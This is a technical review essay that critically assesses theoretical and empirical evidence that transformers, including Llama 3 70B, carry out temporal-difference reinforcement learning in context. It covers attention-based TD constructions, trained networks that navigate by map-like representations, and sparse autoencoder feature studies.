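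The restriction to one layer seriously limits the theorem. All estimates start at zero, so the first TD update has no value to pass back, and a one-layer network that does in-context TD is indistinguishable from one that follows the myopic rule. The family is also broad enough to include, besides the TD weights, weights that perform the first step of residual gradient and weights that make every estimate zero. The theorem is compatible with the result of training, but it doesn't explain why training produced TD.

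*Towards Provable Emergence* extends the theory to deep networks and claims that the TD weights are a global minimiser of its loss in the limit of infinite depth. This loss is the size of the average update that training would make to the weights, so it is zero when training leaves the weights unchanged on average. With the TD weights, the expected error at the query shrinks at least as fast as γ^L as the number of layers L grows, while the output's sensitivity to the weights grows no faster than about L². The product of the error and the sensitivity therefore goes to zero, which is the lowest possible loss. The same result holds for Monte Carlo training.

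The TD weights are a global minimiser, but not necessarily the only one, since any other weights that gave exact values would also bring this loss to zero. The result therefore shows that no change to the TD weights would lower the loss, but not that training must reach them or that no other method would do as well. It also relies on an idealised prompt that lists every state once with the exact probabilities of what comes next, a list that an agent learning from experience doesn't have.

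### Softmax attention

Language models use softmax attention, whose weights are always positive and add up to one. The construction above needs negative scores, so it can't carry over unchanged. *Beyond Linear Attention* replaces it with an algorithm called weighted softmax TD:

v(s) ← v(s) + α Σ_k δ_k K(s_k, s)

Here δ_k is the TD error of step k, and K is the attention weight between the state being updated and the state where that step began. Each state's estimate moves by a weighted average of all the errors in the record, with more weight on steps from similar states.

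Each layer needs two attention heads and two extra rows in the prompt, one for the current value of each state and one for the discounted value of its successor. The first head adds the reward to the discounted successor value, subtracts the current value to get the TD error, and writes the weighted average of these errors into the current-value row. The second head computes the same averages, multiplies them by γ and writes them one column to the left, so that each step also has an updated value for the state it led to. Softmax attention doesn't shift values between columns this way by itself, so the construction uses a fixed shift operation that ordinary language models don't have.

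Softmax changes the result in the two-state example. With the same descriptions and α = 1, each state puts 73% of its attention on the step that starts there and 27% on the other. After one layer, the estimates are 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A gains value before any has propagated back from B through time, because A's attention to B's step adds part of B's error to A's estimate, as if the two states were slightly similar.

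The convergence proof assumes that this spillover is limited. In the long run, more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention must go to steps that start in that same state. This is 95% at γ = 0.9 and 99.5% at γ = 0.99. Under this condition, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a floor that depends on context length. The two-state example converges without meeting the condition, so the condition is stricter than necessary. A network that does meet it barely generalises between states and comes close to keeping a separate estimate for each one. Even then, the guaranteed improvement at γ = 0.9 is less than 5% per layer.

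The paper also proves that these weights minimise a training loss in the limit where first the context length n and then the number of layers L goes to infinity. The order matters because the bound contains a constant times L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n. For 15 layers and γ = 0.9, the numerator is about 10¹⁵, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic context lengths.

In the experiments, three-layer softmax networks learned weights with the predicted signs, and attention became concentrated before the TD pattern appeared. But some weights were fixed in advance to keep the networks from overwriting the state descriptions and rewards. The published picture of the learned weights also comes from the point in training when they best matched the prediction, which makes it weaker evidence than the linear result.

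*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on simulated robot arms. They used an exponential attention score without softmax's normalisation, which lets the network represent curved value functions. They set the attention weights by hand and trained only the numbers that scale each layer's update. TD errors fell on all five kinds of task, such as placing an object on a shelf, whereas a linear-attention network did poorly. A network tuned on one kind of task also worked on others that suited the same measure of similarity between states. It did not work on button pressing, which needed a very different measure.

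These results on harder tasks are useful, but they show how well a built-in algorithm works and don't show that a network learns it by itself. The estimates also contain a constant offset. He and colleagues correctly argue that the offset cancels when comparing states. They also argue that it cancels in TD errors, but this is only approximately right because a fraction 1 − γ of it remains.

### SARSA and actor-critic in one layer

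All of these networks evaluate a given policy. Liang and Lai moved towards control with a block that performs SARSA updates. Its prompt includes the current parameters of a value estimate, and it returns the updated parameters. A second version performs an actor-critic update, in which each TD error corrects both the policy and the value estimate.

Correcting the policy requires knowing how a change in the policy's parameters would affect the probability of each action. The surrounding program does this non-linear calculation in advance and puts the result in the prompt, and the single layer uses it to perform the actor-critic update. When Liang and Lai supplied only the raw descriptions of states and actions, the trained network no longer recovered the exact policy update.

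The network was also trained to reproduce the algorithm's updates. At each step, a program calculated the correct SARSA or actor-critic update, and training reduced the difference between that update and the network's output. This resembles algorithm distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the recorded progress of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Finding SARSA in a network trained to reproduce SARSA's output is much less surprising than finding it in one trained only to estimate values well.

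In return, Liang and Lai could prove more about how training proceeds. If the weights start close enough to correct ones and the training tasks are varied enough, gradient descent in very small steps converges to correct weights exponentially fast. The correct weights form a curve, because doubling one matrix and halving the other gives the same output. The proof doesn't cover arbitrary random starts. In the experiments, the weights that matter started at small random values and still reached the predicted pattern, but the researchers set the blocks that should stay at zero to zero from the beginning.

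The trained networks also worked as learning rules on new tasks. On 100 random tasks with nine states and four actions, they earned about as much reward as the SARSA and actor-critic programs they had imitated. The frozen SARSA network found the shortest safe path in a task where the agent has to walk around a cliff. However, the random tasks had a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward three steps later counted for an eighth as much as an immediate one. This makes them a weak test of passing value back over long delays.

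### Updates as a chain of thought

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, built a single linear-attention layer that performs policy evaluation by repeatedly updating parameters w. The last column of the prompt contains the current w. The layer's attention score between that column and each past step equals the step's TD error, and its output is a new column with the updated w. The system appends this column to the prompt and runs the layer again.

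In the two-state example, the appended columns would contain (0, 0.5) and then (0.225, 0.75), the same estimates that two layers produced above. The number of updates now depends on how many columns the network generates, so one layer can perform any number of updates.

The paper proves that the error falls geometrically with the number of generated columns until it reaches a floor. This floor is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the amount of experience in the prompt, so generating more columns cannot make up for too little experience.

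Networks whose weights were all free to change learned weights close to the constructed ones when trained on 5,000 random tasks, with 16 generated columns each time. A theorem shows that the constructed weights minimise a training loss as the number of generated columns goes to infinity. It assumes all training data come from one task under one policy, a narrower setting than the experiment's.

This is "chain of thought" only in a loose sense, because the network feeds an exact vector back into itself, whereas a language model normally has to pick a token, which discards most of the information in its final activations. To do the same thing in text, a language model would have to write out its estimates as numbers and read them back correctly.

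### From matrices to language models

The first obstacle to applying these results to language models is the format of the prompt. In the constructions, each column of the prompt contains the current state, the discounted next state and the reward in fixed places. A language model reads something like a transcript, where these are spread over many tokens. Its early layers would have to recognise the states, represent them consistently and gather the parts of each step at one position. Language models can plausibly do some of this, but none of the proofs cover it.

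Another problem is that the layer-by-layer construction of Wang and colleagues lets every past step receive information from every other, including later ones. In a standard language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The step from A in the two-state example would then receive nothing from the later step from B, and V(A) would stay at zero however many layers the network had. A longer record in which the agent returns to A after the reward would help, but the resulting computation would no longer be the batch update in the theorem. The chain-of-thought version avoids the problem because its new columns need information only from earlier ones.

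These small networks were also trained on thousands of tasks whose targets were values or exact parameter updates, whereas language models learn mainly to predict text, and many are later trained on rewards. Even in the small networks, in-context TD did not appear when the tasks were too similar. Four of the six papers share an author, Shangtong Zhang, and run their training experiments on versions of the same chain of states, so they should not be counted as six independent pieces of evidence.

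The SARSA and actor-critic results are the closest to an agent that improves itself, but they depend most on outside help. The network performs the learning step, and an external program does the acting. In the external loop of Brooks and colleagues, the program did the learning using outcomes predicted by the language model, so neither system shows a single model both learning and acting.

The constructions show that transformers can perform TD learning in a forward pass. The mechanism is simple, and GPT-3's 96 layers would leave room for dozens of updates. The hypothesis that language models do this is therefore reasonable, but the constructions are not evidence that any pretrained model does.

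The constructions also suggest that if a model learned by TD from layer to layer, signals at past steps should resemble rewards in early layers and prediction errors in later ones. Value estimates should spread backwards from the reward, reaching the state just before it first and more distant states several layers later. Changing the reward in the prompt should shift those estimates in the same order. There would be no reason to expect this pattern in a model that worked by copying good attempts.

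Researchers need such internal evidence even for small networks, since Fang and Rajan found a trained transformer that learns from reward by another method.

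## A trained transformer that learns from reward by another method

Networks that learn from reward with their weights fixed predate today's large language models, and researchers have trained them to produce quite different outputs. The choice of output affects what we can conclude from a network's internals, since a network trained to report values can be expected to represent them.

### Values, learning histories and best actions

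In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. At each step the network received an observation, its last action and the last reward, and it output action probabilities and an estimate of the current state's value. An actor-critic algorithm adjusted the weights over many tasks. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new two-armed bandits. It tried both arms and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms.

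The learning in the network's activations differed from the algorithm that had trained it. In a bandit task whose payout rates sometimes switched, its choices implied learning rates thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 used in training, and these learning rates rose when the switches became more frequent.

A two-step task showed another difference. The first choice leads to its usual second state 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, and either state may give a reward. If a rare transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner, which stores values for actions but has no map of the task, becomes more likely to repeat its first choice. A model-based learner uses a map, so it switches to the choice that usually leads to the rewarding state. The network had learned from a model-free algorithm but behaved like a model-based learner. Its prediction errors closely matched those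 of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match) and had almost no relation to model-free ones.

The researchers calculated the prediction errors from the network's value output, which training had already pushed towards accurate values, so the errors do not show that the network computes such a signal internally. Some hidden units did track recent actions, rewards and the value of a choice, but the same units fed both outputs, so training on value would encourage this anyway. In a variant, the network received a prediction error as input instead of the reward, and raising or lowering that input changed its later choices. This shows that the network could use an error signal supplied from outside, but not that it could compute one.

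Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used a transformer with no value output. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms learning many separate tasks, and trained the transformer to predict the next action in the records. The actions get better over the course of a record, so to predict them accurately the transformer must infer from the history how the policy will improve. This worked well only when the context spanned several episodes.

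The trained transformer improved at new tasks by itself. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer came close to the best possible score, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to learn this way in most of the tasks, presumably because its training data contained no examples of learning to imitate.

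A transformer trained by algorithm distillation can learn from less experience than its source algorithm. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the records, the transformer learned to improve in larger steps. But *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) points out that these models tend to inherit the source algorithm's inefficient behaviour. Laskin and colleagues reported no analysis of the transformer's internals. Any value estimates found there would have been hard to interpret, because the source algorithms kept such estimates and the transformer might have learned to reproduce them.

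In a simpler method called decision pretraining, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to take a record of steps from a task, plus a query state, and output the best action in that state. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in a dark 10-by-10 room where the agent gets a reward only at an invisible goal. Given records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, the transformer earned 61.5 on goals that were not used in training. It could also combine parts of two recorded routes to reach a third goal.

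Although its training did not reward exploration, the transformer explored bandits about as well as algorithms designed to do so. This makes sense because it outputs a probability for each arm. If the record leaves a 30% chance that the second arm is best, a well-trained network gives that arm a probability of 30%, and software that samples from the output will choose it 30% of the time. Choosing each arm with the probability that it is best is called Thompson sampling. Its general form, posterior sampling, draws one possible task according to its probability given the evidence, then acts optimally for that task.

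Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of their method chooses actions with the same probabilities as posterior sampling if the network fits its training distribution perfectly. The theorem is about the network's outputs, so it doesn't show that the network lists possible tasks internally or computes a value for any of them.

A transformer that learns from reward could use many different algorithms internally. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues showed that transformer layers can perform TD updates, and *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that transformers can also implement Thompson sampling and UCB-VI, an algorithm that estimates the rules of a task and plans with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The training target also does not determine what a network will represent. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) probed small transformers trained on outcomes, one-step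 rewards or a teacher's choices. The probes recovered the relative odds of competing hypotheses, although none of the networks had been trained to output them.

### Finding the way after one reward

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, used decision pretraining to train a three-layer transformer based on GPT-2, then examined how it chose its actions. The tasks were set in 5-by-5 gridworlds and tree-shaped mazes.

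The context contained memory tokens, each recording a step of past experience, and a query token for the agent's current state. Test environments used observations the network had not seen in training, so it had to infer from the memory tokens which observations belonged to neighbouring places and where the reward was.

After finding the reward once, the transformer achieved a near-maximal return. It also took shortcuts that were not in its recorded experience in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. Copying a past route cannot explain these shortcuts. Tabular Q-learning also has trouble explaining them, because it has no experience for estimating the value of a step the agent has never taken.

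Fang and Rajan compared the transformer with tabular Q-learning and with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Both learned much more slowly than the transformer. This is a somewhat unfair comparison of learning ability, since the transformer had already trained on many similar environments and the other two had no prior training. Methods that use values also need not learn slowly. If all Q-values start at zero, a first pass through a successful episode in its original order changes only the value of the last step, but replaying the episode many times can update the values of earlier steps, all the way back to the first.

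The transformer's small number of layers is better evidence that it was not doing TD updates layer by layer. In the constructions with TD updates, each layer passes value back by one step. If a three-layer network worked this way and kept a separate value for each square, only squares within three steps of the reward would get any value. With the reward in a corner of the 5-by-5 grid, the other 15 squares would stay at zero, and the network would have no basis for choosing a direction from them. This argument doesn't exclude other ways of computing values, so Fang and Rajan had to look for them directly.

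### How the layers build a map

The network begins with observations that differ in every environment. As its layers combine information from the memory tokens, its representations come to reflect how places are connected instead of just what the agent observes there. Two steps that share a state can show how three places are connected, and further steps extend the map.

Fang and Rajan also found that the network aligned its representations across environments with different observations, so that corresponding positions had similar representations. This lets the same weights choose an action in each environment. Without this alignment, the network would have to relearn what "left of the reward" looks like in each set of observations. Fang and Rajan compare these representations to those of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, brain regions involved in memory and navigation.

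Fang and Rajan's network developed a map even though it was trained on best actions, which is a little surprising. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 models trained to predict random walks in grid environments developed a map-like representation, while those trained to generate shortest paths relied on explicit directions in the input. Fang and Rajan's network, however, had to choose actions in unfamiliar environments from a record of experience. It probably needed a map because the input provided no simpler way to relate the query to the reward.

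Finding a map inside a network doesn't show how the network uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a map from the model's outputs and concluded that it was far from the real one. An analysis of the model's internals found a highly accurate map, even though the model navigated unreliably. A network can also have a good map and choose good actions without using the map to calculate values or simulate a route.

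### The search for values

In an open grid, the value of a square depends on the number of steps to the reward. This number usually increases with the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, but squares that are equally many steps away can be at different straight-line distances. Suppose that reaching the reward gives 1 and ends the episode, and that γ is 0.8.

| Position relative to the reward | Steps | Value under the best policy | Straight-line distance |
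|---|---|---|---|
| 4 squares across | 4 | 0.512 | 4.00 |
| 3 across, 1 up | 4 | 0.512 | 3.16 |
| 2 across, 2 up | 4 | 0.512 | 2.83 |

A network should treat these squares alike if it represents value but not if it represents geometry. Fang and Rajan found that Euclidean distance fitted the activations better than true value did. Without this comparison, a probe for value could have done reasonably well just because squares close to the reward are worth more.

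The branching mazes are a harder test for the geometric explanation, because two places that are close in a straight line can be far apart along the corridors. Value probes in these mazes reached an r² of at most 0.53, with γ = 0.8. That correlation is substantial, but it leaves about half of the variation in value unexplained. This is hard to reconcile with a network that chooses accurately by comparing values.

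A weak probe result cannot prove that the network doesn't encode value, since it might do so in a form the probe misses. The case that it doesn't encode value is stronger because Fang and Rajan also describe another way to choose the right action, one that would produce some correlation with value as a side effect.

### The search for a step-by-step plan

Without values, the network might have used its map to plan. Starting from the query, it would look up where one action leads, then the next, until it reached the reward. The longest direct route in a 5-by-5 grid takes eight steps, which is too many for three layers if each layer looks up one step.

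The network could get around this limit by joining pairs of steps in one layer, joining those pairs into four-step routes in the next, and joining those into eight-step routes in the third. Its depth therefore does not rule out planning, and ruling it out required tests of the computation itself.

Fang and Rajan used attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output, to see which memories affected a decision. They also masked attention, which stops one token from using information from others. A network that plans from the query should depend on memories of the steps between the query and the reward, and on a sequence of lookups in which each result determines the next. The tests did not support the idea that the network plans this way. Its learned strategies matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning.

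### What the memory tokens store

As a memory token passes through the layers, it can take in information from other memories and come to hold the result of a computation as well as the original experience. Fang and Rajan found that the network relied on these cached results. At decision time, the query token attends to the memory tokens and retrieves information that is already close to what it needs to choose an action.

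TD learning also stores the results of past computation, as values. The important difference is what the memory tokens contain, which Fang and Rajan propose depends on the environment.

In the gridworlds, the network uses its experience to place the new observations on a common two-dimensional map. It then compares the position of the query with that of the reward and chooses an action that moves towards the reward. If the reward is three squares to the right and two squares up, right and up are equally good. The network needs neither the value of the neighbouring squares nor the full route. This also explains the shortcuts, because the direction to the reward does not depend on where the agent has walked before. The method would fail if a wall stood between the query position and the reward, because the correct first move might then point away from the reward.

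Direction on a flat map is a poor guide in a branching maze, but the network can rely on there being only one route between any two places. It uses the memory tokens to identify the route from the entrance to the reward. If the query is on that route, the network takes the branch that leads to the reward. Otherwise, it goes back towards the entrance until it reaches the route.

In a maze with three levels of junctions, two branches at each junction, and a reward at one of the eight dead ends, only three of the seven junctions are on the route to the reward. The network has to retrieve the correct branch at those three. At the other four junctions and the seven dead ends without a reward, the best action is to go back. The network can therefore act perfectly with three stored choices and a default of going back, without calculating the value of any place.

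This would also explain the moderate correlation with value in these mazes. Places on the route tend to be closer to the reward, so a marker for the route would partly predict value even if the network did not use value.

These proposed algorithms fit the behaviour, the representations and the interventions. They are less certain than the TD constructions of Jiuqi Wang and colleagues, where the weights specify each update exactly, but they are specific enough to test. One could put a wall in the gridworld, or change the cached marker for a junction and check whether the network takes the other branch.

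### Why the training target limits the lesson

Good learning from reward does not imply that a network uses TD learning internally. Fang and Rajan's network adapts to new environments, handles delayed reward and finds routes that nobody showed it. Success on these behavioural tests might otherwise suggest TD learning.

The result is much weaker as evidence that language models do not use TD learning. Fang and Rajan trained their network on optimal actions, which had to come from a source that already had the solution. The target for a query was "left" or "right", whether the reward was one step away or eight. Training therefore did not directly require the network to represent expected reward. The recurrent network of Jane Wang and colleagues was explicitly trained to estimate value, which biased it in the opposite direction.

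Language models are not normally trained on the best action for every state. They also have many more layers, and some of their tasks require more than the direction to a single goal. An agent choosing between a small prize nearby and a larger one further away has to weigh size against delay, as in the two-room task, and knowing where both prizes are is not enough to make that choice. Training Fang and Rajan's network on reward in mazes with two such prizes would be a good way to test whether it starts to represent values once its choices depend on them.

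## Llama 3 70B: features that track temporal difference errors

Meta trained Llama 3 70B mainly to predict the next token of ordinary text, with no targets for values or best actions. If Llama contains something like a TD error, it developed without direct training. Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for one in three tasks: a short game that Llama played, a grid where it predicted another agent's moves, and a stream of words without rewards.

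### A game with a delayed reward

In the study's version of the Two-Step Task, Llama first picks left or right. One side leads to a state called apple and the other to one called orange, and neither move earns points. Llama then picks left or right again, receives points, and the episode ends. In the standard version, the same choices always have the same results. The prompt tells Llama that it is "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and describes every earlier episode in plain sentences. Each of the 100 separate runs had 30 episodes. A random policy made the choices in the first 7 episodes of every run, to give Llama variety to learn from, and Llama made the rest.

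Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than chance and often found the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed at about chance level.

The first choice shows whether a learner is myopic, because it never earns points itself. A myopic learner can find out which button to press in the apple or orange state, but it never learns which of the two states to go to. To see which kind of learner Llama resembled, Demircan and colleagues fitted several models to its choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood. This is the sum of −ln p over all the choices, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice Llama made, so a lower score means a better fit.

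They don't state how many choices they scored. If they scored two choices in each of 3,000 episodes, the total would be 6,000, and a coin flip would score 6,000 × ln 2, or about 4,159. If they left out the random episodes, the total would be 4,600, and a coin flip would score about 3,188. The percentages below are geometric means.

| Model | Score | Typical p, if 4,600 choices | Typical p, if 6,000 choices |
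|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 | 55% | 63% |
| Myopic | 2,864 | 54% | 62% |
| Coin flip | 3,188 or 4,159 | 50% | 50% |
| Repetition | 5,745 | 29% | 38% |

Q-learning beats chance by either measure but is far from a complete description of Llama's behavior. Its advantage over the myopic model is 135 points in total, or 1.35 per run, which means the choices in an average run are about four times as probable under Q-learning. This advantage is small but consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant (p = 0.001), so Llama's first choices do seem to depend on later rewards.

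The repetition model, which predicts that Llama will repeat whatever it has often picked in a state, does much worse than a coin flip, so it is a weak baseline. A version with an adjustable repetition strength could have matched the coin flip with that strength set to zero. Habit may still explain some of the behaviour, and Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

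A reviewer of the paper proposed a stronger alternative called Look-up, which finds the episode with the highest reward and favours the action taken in the current state during that episode. Q-learning also predicted Llama's choices better than Look-up. But the paper doesn't compare Q-learning with a Monte Carlo learner, which would credit the final points directly to the first choice and so learn much the same preferences as Q-learning.

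### The feature in block 34

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of Llama's 80 layers on the residual stream at the word "pick", just before each choice. They also recorded two variants of the game in which either the rewards or the results of the first choice changed halfway through. The three versions together provided 18,000 recordings.

The feature that best matched the TD error of the Q-learning model was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, which means the two share only about a third of their variation. The feature jumped when Llama received unexpected points or landed in an unexpected state, including after the changes. The changes are a useful control because the states kept their names while their values changed, so a feature that only recognised the word "apple" wouldn't behave this way.

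At each point, the researchers used the TD error averaged over the last four transitions, rather than the textbook error for a single transition. They chose four partly because it matched Llama's activations well. In this game, four transitions make two episodes, and adding up the errors within an episode removes most of what is distinctive about TD learning.

Suppose the first choice has an estimated value of 3, the second choice has an estimated value of 5 and is the best available, and the episode ends with a reward of 8 points. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the two TD errors are 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95 and 8 − 5 = 3, which sum to 4.95. A Monte Carlo learner's error for the first choice would be nearly the same, 0.99 × 8 − 3 = 4.92, because the value of the second state almost cancels out of the TD sum. It cancels less completely when the second choice was not the best one, or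 when the four transitions start in the middle of an episode. Even so, the correlation is poor evidence that Llama learns by TD rather than by Monte Carlo.

To test whether Llama's play depended on the feature, the researchers set it to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature in block 34 least correlated with the TD error did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning, so damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction can't explain the result. But the least correlated feature may hardly vary during the game, in which case removing it would do nothing. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as the most recent reward.

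They also multiplied the feature by −10, which the 2024 preprint described as clamping it at −10. Features in later blocks then matched both Q-values and TD errors much less closely. This would be expected if later blocks use the error to update values, but it could also happen because these SAE features are never negative in normal operation, so a large negative value produces activations that Llama never encounters. If the feature is a TD error, flipping its sign should also make Llama start to avoid choices that had earned high rewards. That would be stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't report it.

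### Predicting the moves of a Q-learner

For the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a 5-by-5 grid. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other step. Llama received each agent's history as text, with coordinates, moves and points, and predicted the agent's next move. The predictions improved as the history grew.

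This could happen without any attention to reward, because the agents stopped exploring after 15 episodes and then followed much the same route each time. So the researchers tried three other versions of the text with the same moves:

- With rewards set randomly to 1 or −1, Llama's predictions were worse.
- With no rewards, they were also worse, but only later in the history and by no more than about seven percentage points.
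- With the plus and minus signs swapped, the loss was smaller than with no rewards.

The last result doesn't fit well with the idea that Llama learns values from these rewards. Swapping the signs makes the goal the only square that gives a negative reward, which should mislead a value learner more than having no rewards at all. The result would make more sense if Llama partly used the unusual reward, whatever its sign, to locate the goal.

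SAE features in Llama matched the agents' Q-values better than they matched myopic values or the values of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. The same was true of the TD errors in most blocks. The researchers then ablated four features at once, to get a stronger effect than ablating one. Each feature came from a different block, from block 40 onwards, and correlated at 0.75 or higher with the TD error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while ablating the least correlated features in the same blocks made very little difference.

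In this small grid, Look-up made nearly the same predictions as Llama. The researchers therefore built a 7-by-7 grid and changed the starting square in every episode. Look-up's predictions fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. On squares the agent had crossed before only in episodes that started elsewhere, Llama's probabilities matched those of an ε-greedy Q-learner.

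Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama "is indeed doing TD learning". The larger grid is good evidence against Look-up, but there are other explanations. Fang and Rajan's transformer navigated open grids by comparing its position with the reward's. This would have been even easier for Llama, which had the coordinates in its prompt. In a grid where the player loses a point with every step, a feature that tracks distance to the goal would also correlate strongly with Q-values. They control for recent reward but not for position.

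### A learner, or a model of one

Even a perfect match between the feature and the TD errors in Grid World would not show what the feature is for. The TD errors belonged to the agent whose moves were in the prompt, and Llama never acted. A learner's next move is easier to predict with an estimate of what the learner expects and what has surprised it. Training on text could well favour such estimates, since much of what people write is about characters who want things and learn from disappointment. A model could therefore track another agent's errors without using them to change any policy of its own.

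A simple experiment could help separate the two by having Llama read the history of an agent that prefers to lose points. When that agent unexpectedly gains a point, a feature that models the agent should represent a negative prediction error, while a feature that evaluates outcomes by their points should represent a positive one. Demircan and colleagues did not test this, and all their Grid World agents learned by the same rule from the rewards in the text.

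The Two-Step Task is better evidence of self-improvement because Llama's predictions are its actions, and their results appear in its next prompt. Because the prompt describes "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", Llama may only be predicting what such an agent would do. This makes little difference within the game, since if a simulated learner picks the actions, sees the rewards and does better as a result, the system as a whole learns. But the result doesn't show whether Llama tracks TD errors in other settings, where no prompt assigns it such a role.

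Evidence from one task also can't make up for what is missing from the other, because Demircan and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each. Nobody knows whether the feature that affected Llama's own play is related to the four that affected its predictions of others.

### A graph without rewards

TD learning can also work without rewards. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often an agent should expect to visit each state in the future. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted:

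M(s, s′) = E[Σ_t γ^t 1(s_t = s′) | s_0 = s]

The term 1(s_t = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. In the earlier loop, A leads to B and B leads back to A, with γ = 0.9. An agent that starts in A returns there every second step, so M(A, A) = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26. It visits B one step after each visit to A, so M(A, B) = 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74. Leaving B earns a reward of 1 and leaving A earns nothing, so V(A) = 5.26 × 0 + 4.74 × 1 = 4.74, the same value as before. If the rewards change, an agent with this table can recalculate every value at once.

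An agent can learn the table with a separate TD error for each possible s′, in which a visit takes the place of a reward:

δ(s′) = 1(s_t = s′) + γM(s_{t+1}, s′) − M(s_t, s′)

To test for this, Demircan and colleagues created a graph of 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each node had four neighbours, and two bottleneck nodes in each community connected it to the others. Each node was named with a common word. Llama saw the words along a random walk through the graph and had to predict the next one. The walk was equally likely to move to any of the four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama reached this accuracy after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3% overall.

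Its activations also reflected the shape of the whole graph. Nodes in the same community ended up close together, as they do in the successor representation. A linear classifier could identify bottleneck nodes from the activations, even in new runs with different node names, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information.

The main alternative was a learner that counts how often each node follows each other node and stores the results as a transition matrix. SAE features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (0.62) than with the transition matrix (0.49). The gap was wider for the learning signals, where correlations reached 0.60 for the TD errors but only 0.18 for the counting learner's surprise at each step. Ablating the feature that best matched the TD error, in block 64, reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the communities in the next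 block. Guessing among the 15 names would give 6.7%, so Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing.

This is a real effect, but the paper reports no control ablation for this task. The comparison of learning signals is also uneven, because the TD error was an average over the entire history while the surprise signal applied to one step at a time. Smooth signals match each other more easily than signals that fluctuate from step to step.

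There is a more basic problem with inferring TD learning from a successor representation. If T is the transition matrix and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

The powers of T describe where the walk can be after two steps, three steps and so on. Any process that chains single steps can therefore produce something like M, even without calculating a prediction error.

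### Graph shapes from mixing neighbours

Other work on similar tasks suggests what such a process could be. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks on grids and rings of unrelated words. With enough context, the average activations for the words formed the shape of the graph. The researchers measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring nodes. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly, and they suggest that the model implicitly minimises it.

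Their explanation involves no rewards, values or TD errors. They proved that, under some technical conditions, activations that minimise the energy have the graph's spectral embedding as their two main directions of variation. The spectral embedding is a standard way to draw a graph so that neighbours are close together. In the graph of Demircan and colleagues, every node has the same number of neighbours, so the spectral embedding and the successor representation have the same underlying axes (eigenvectors). A two-dimensional picture that resembles one should resemble the other, so it can't show which account is right.

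*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog series, offers an even simpler explanation. An induction circuit uses two types of attention head to predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text. In a random walk, the word that followed last time is always a neighbour, so this rule never gives an invalid answer. The first type of head copies information from the previous token into the current one. Since the previous word is also always a neighbour, each word's activation becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours.

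The post tests both parts of this on Llama 3.1 8B with a 4-by-4 grid. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model gives to valid next words, starts at about 0.90. Ablating the 32 strongest induction heads lowers it to about 0.40 but leaves the grid shape intact. Ablating the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowers it to about 0.30 and destroys the grid shape. Ablating 32 random heads lowers accuracy only to about 0.85. A separate simulation, without a language model, represents each word as a list of random numbers. Adding the average of the neighbouring words' lists to each word's list is enough to produce a clear grid.

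This mixing step multiplies the original vectors by I + T, which resembles the start of the series for M. Repeating it in later layers adds longer paths. If Llama 3 70B does the same, its features should match the successor representation better than the transition matrix, and the match should grow over the blocks. Demircan and colleagues observed both, and took the better match to the successor representation as evidence for TD learning.

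The mixing account also has gaps. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, so it isn't clear why the grid shape takes so long to appear. In the Llama 3 70B experiment, commas separated the words, so the relevant heads would have to attend more than one token back. The post covers only the 4-by-4 grid and doesn't address how a single classifier could identify bottleneck nodes across runs with different names. But for the graph task, the mixing account seems at least as plausible as TD learning, and it relies on attention heads that researchers have already identified.

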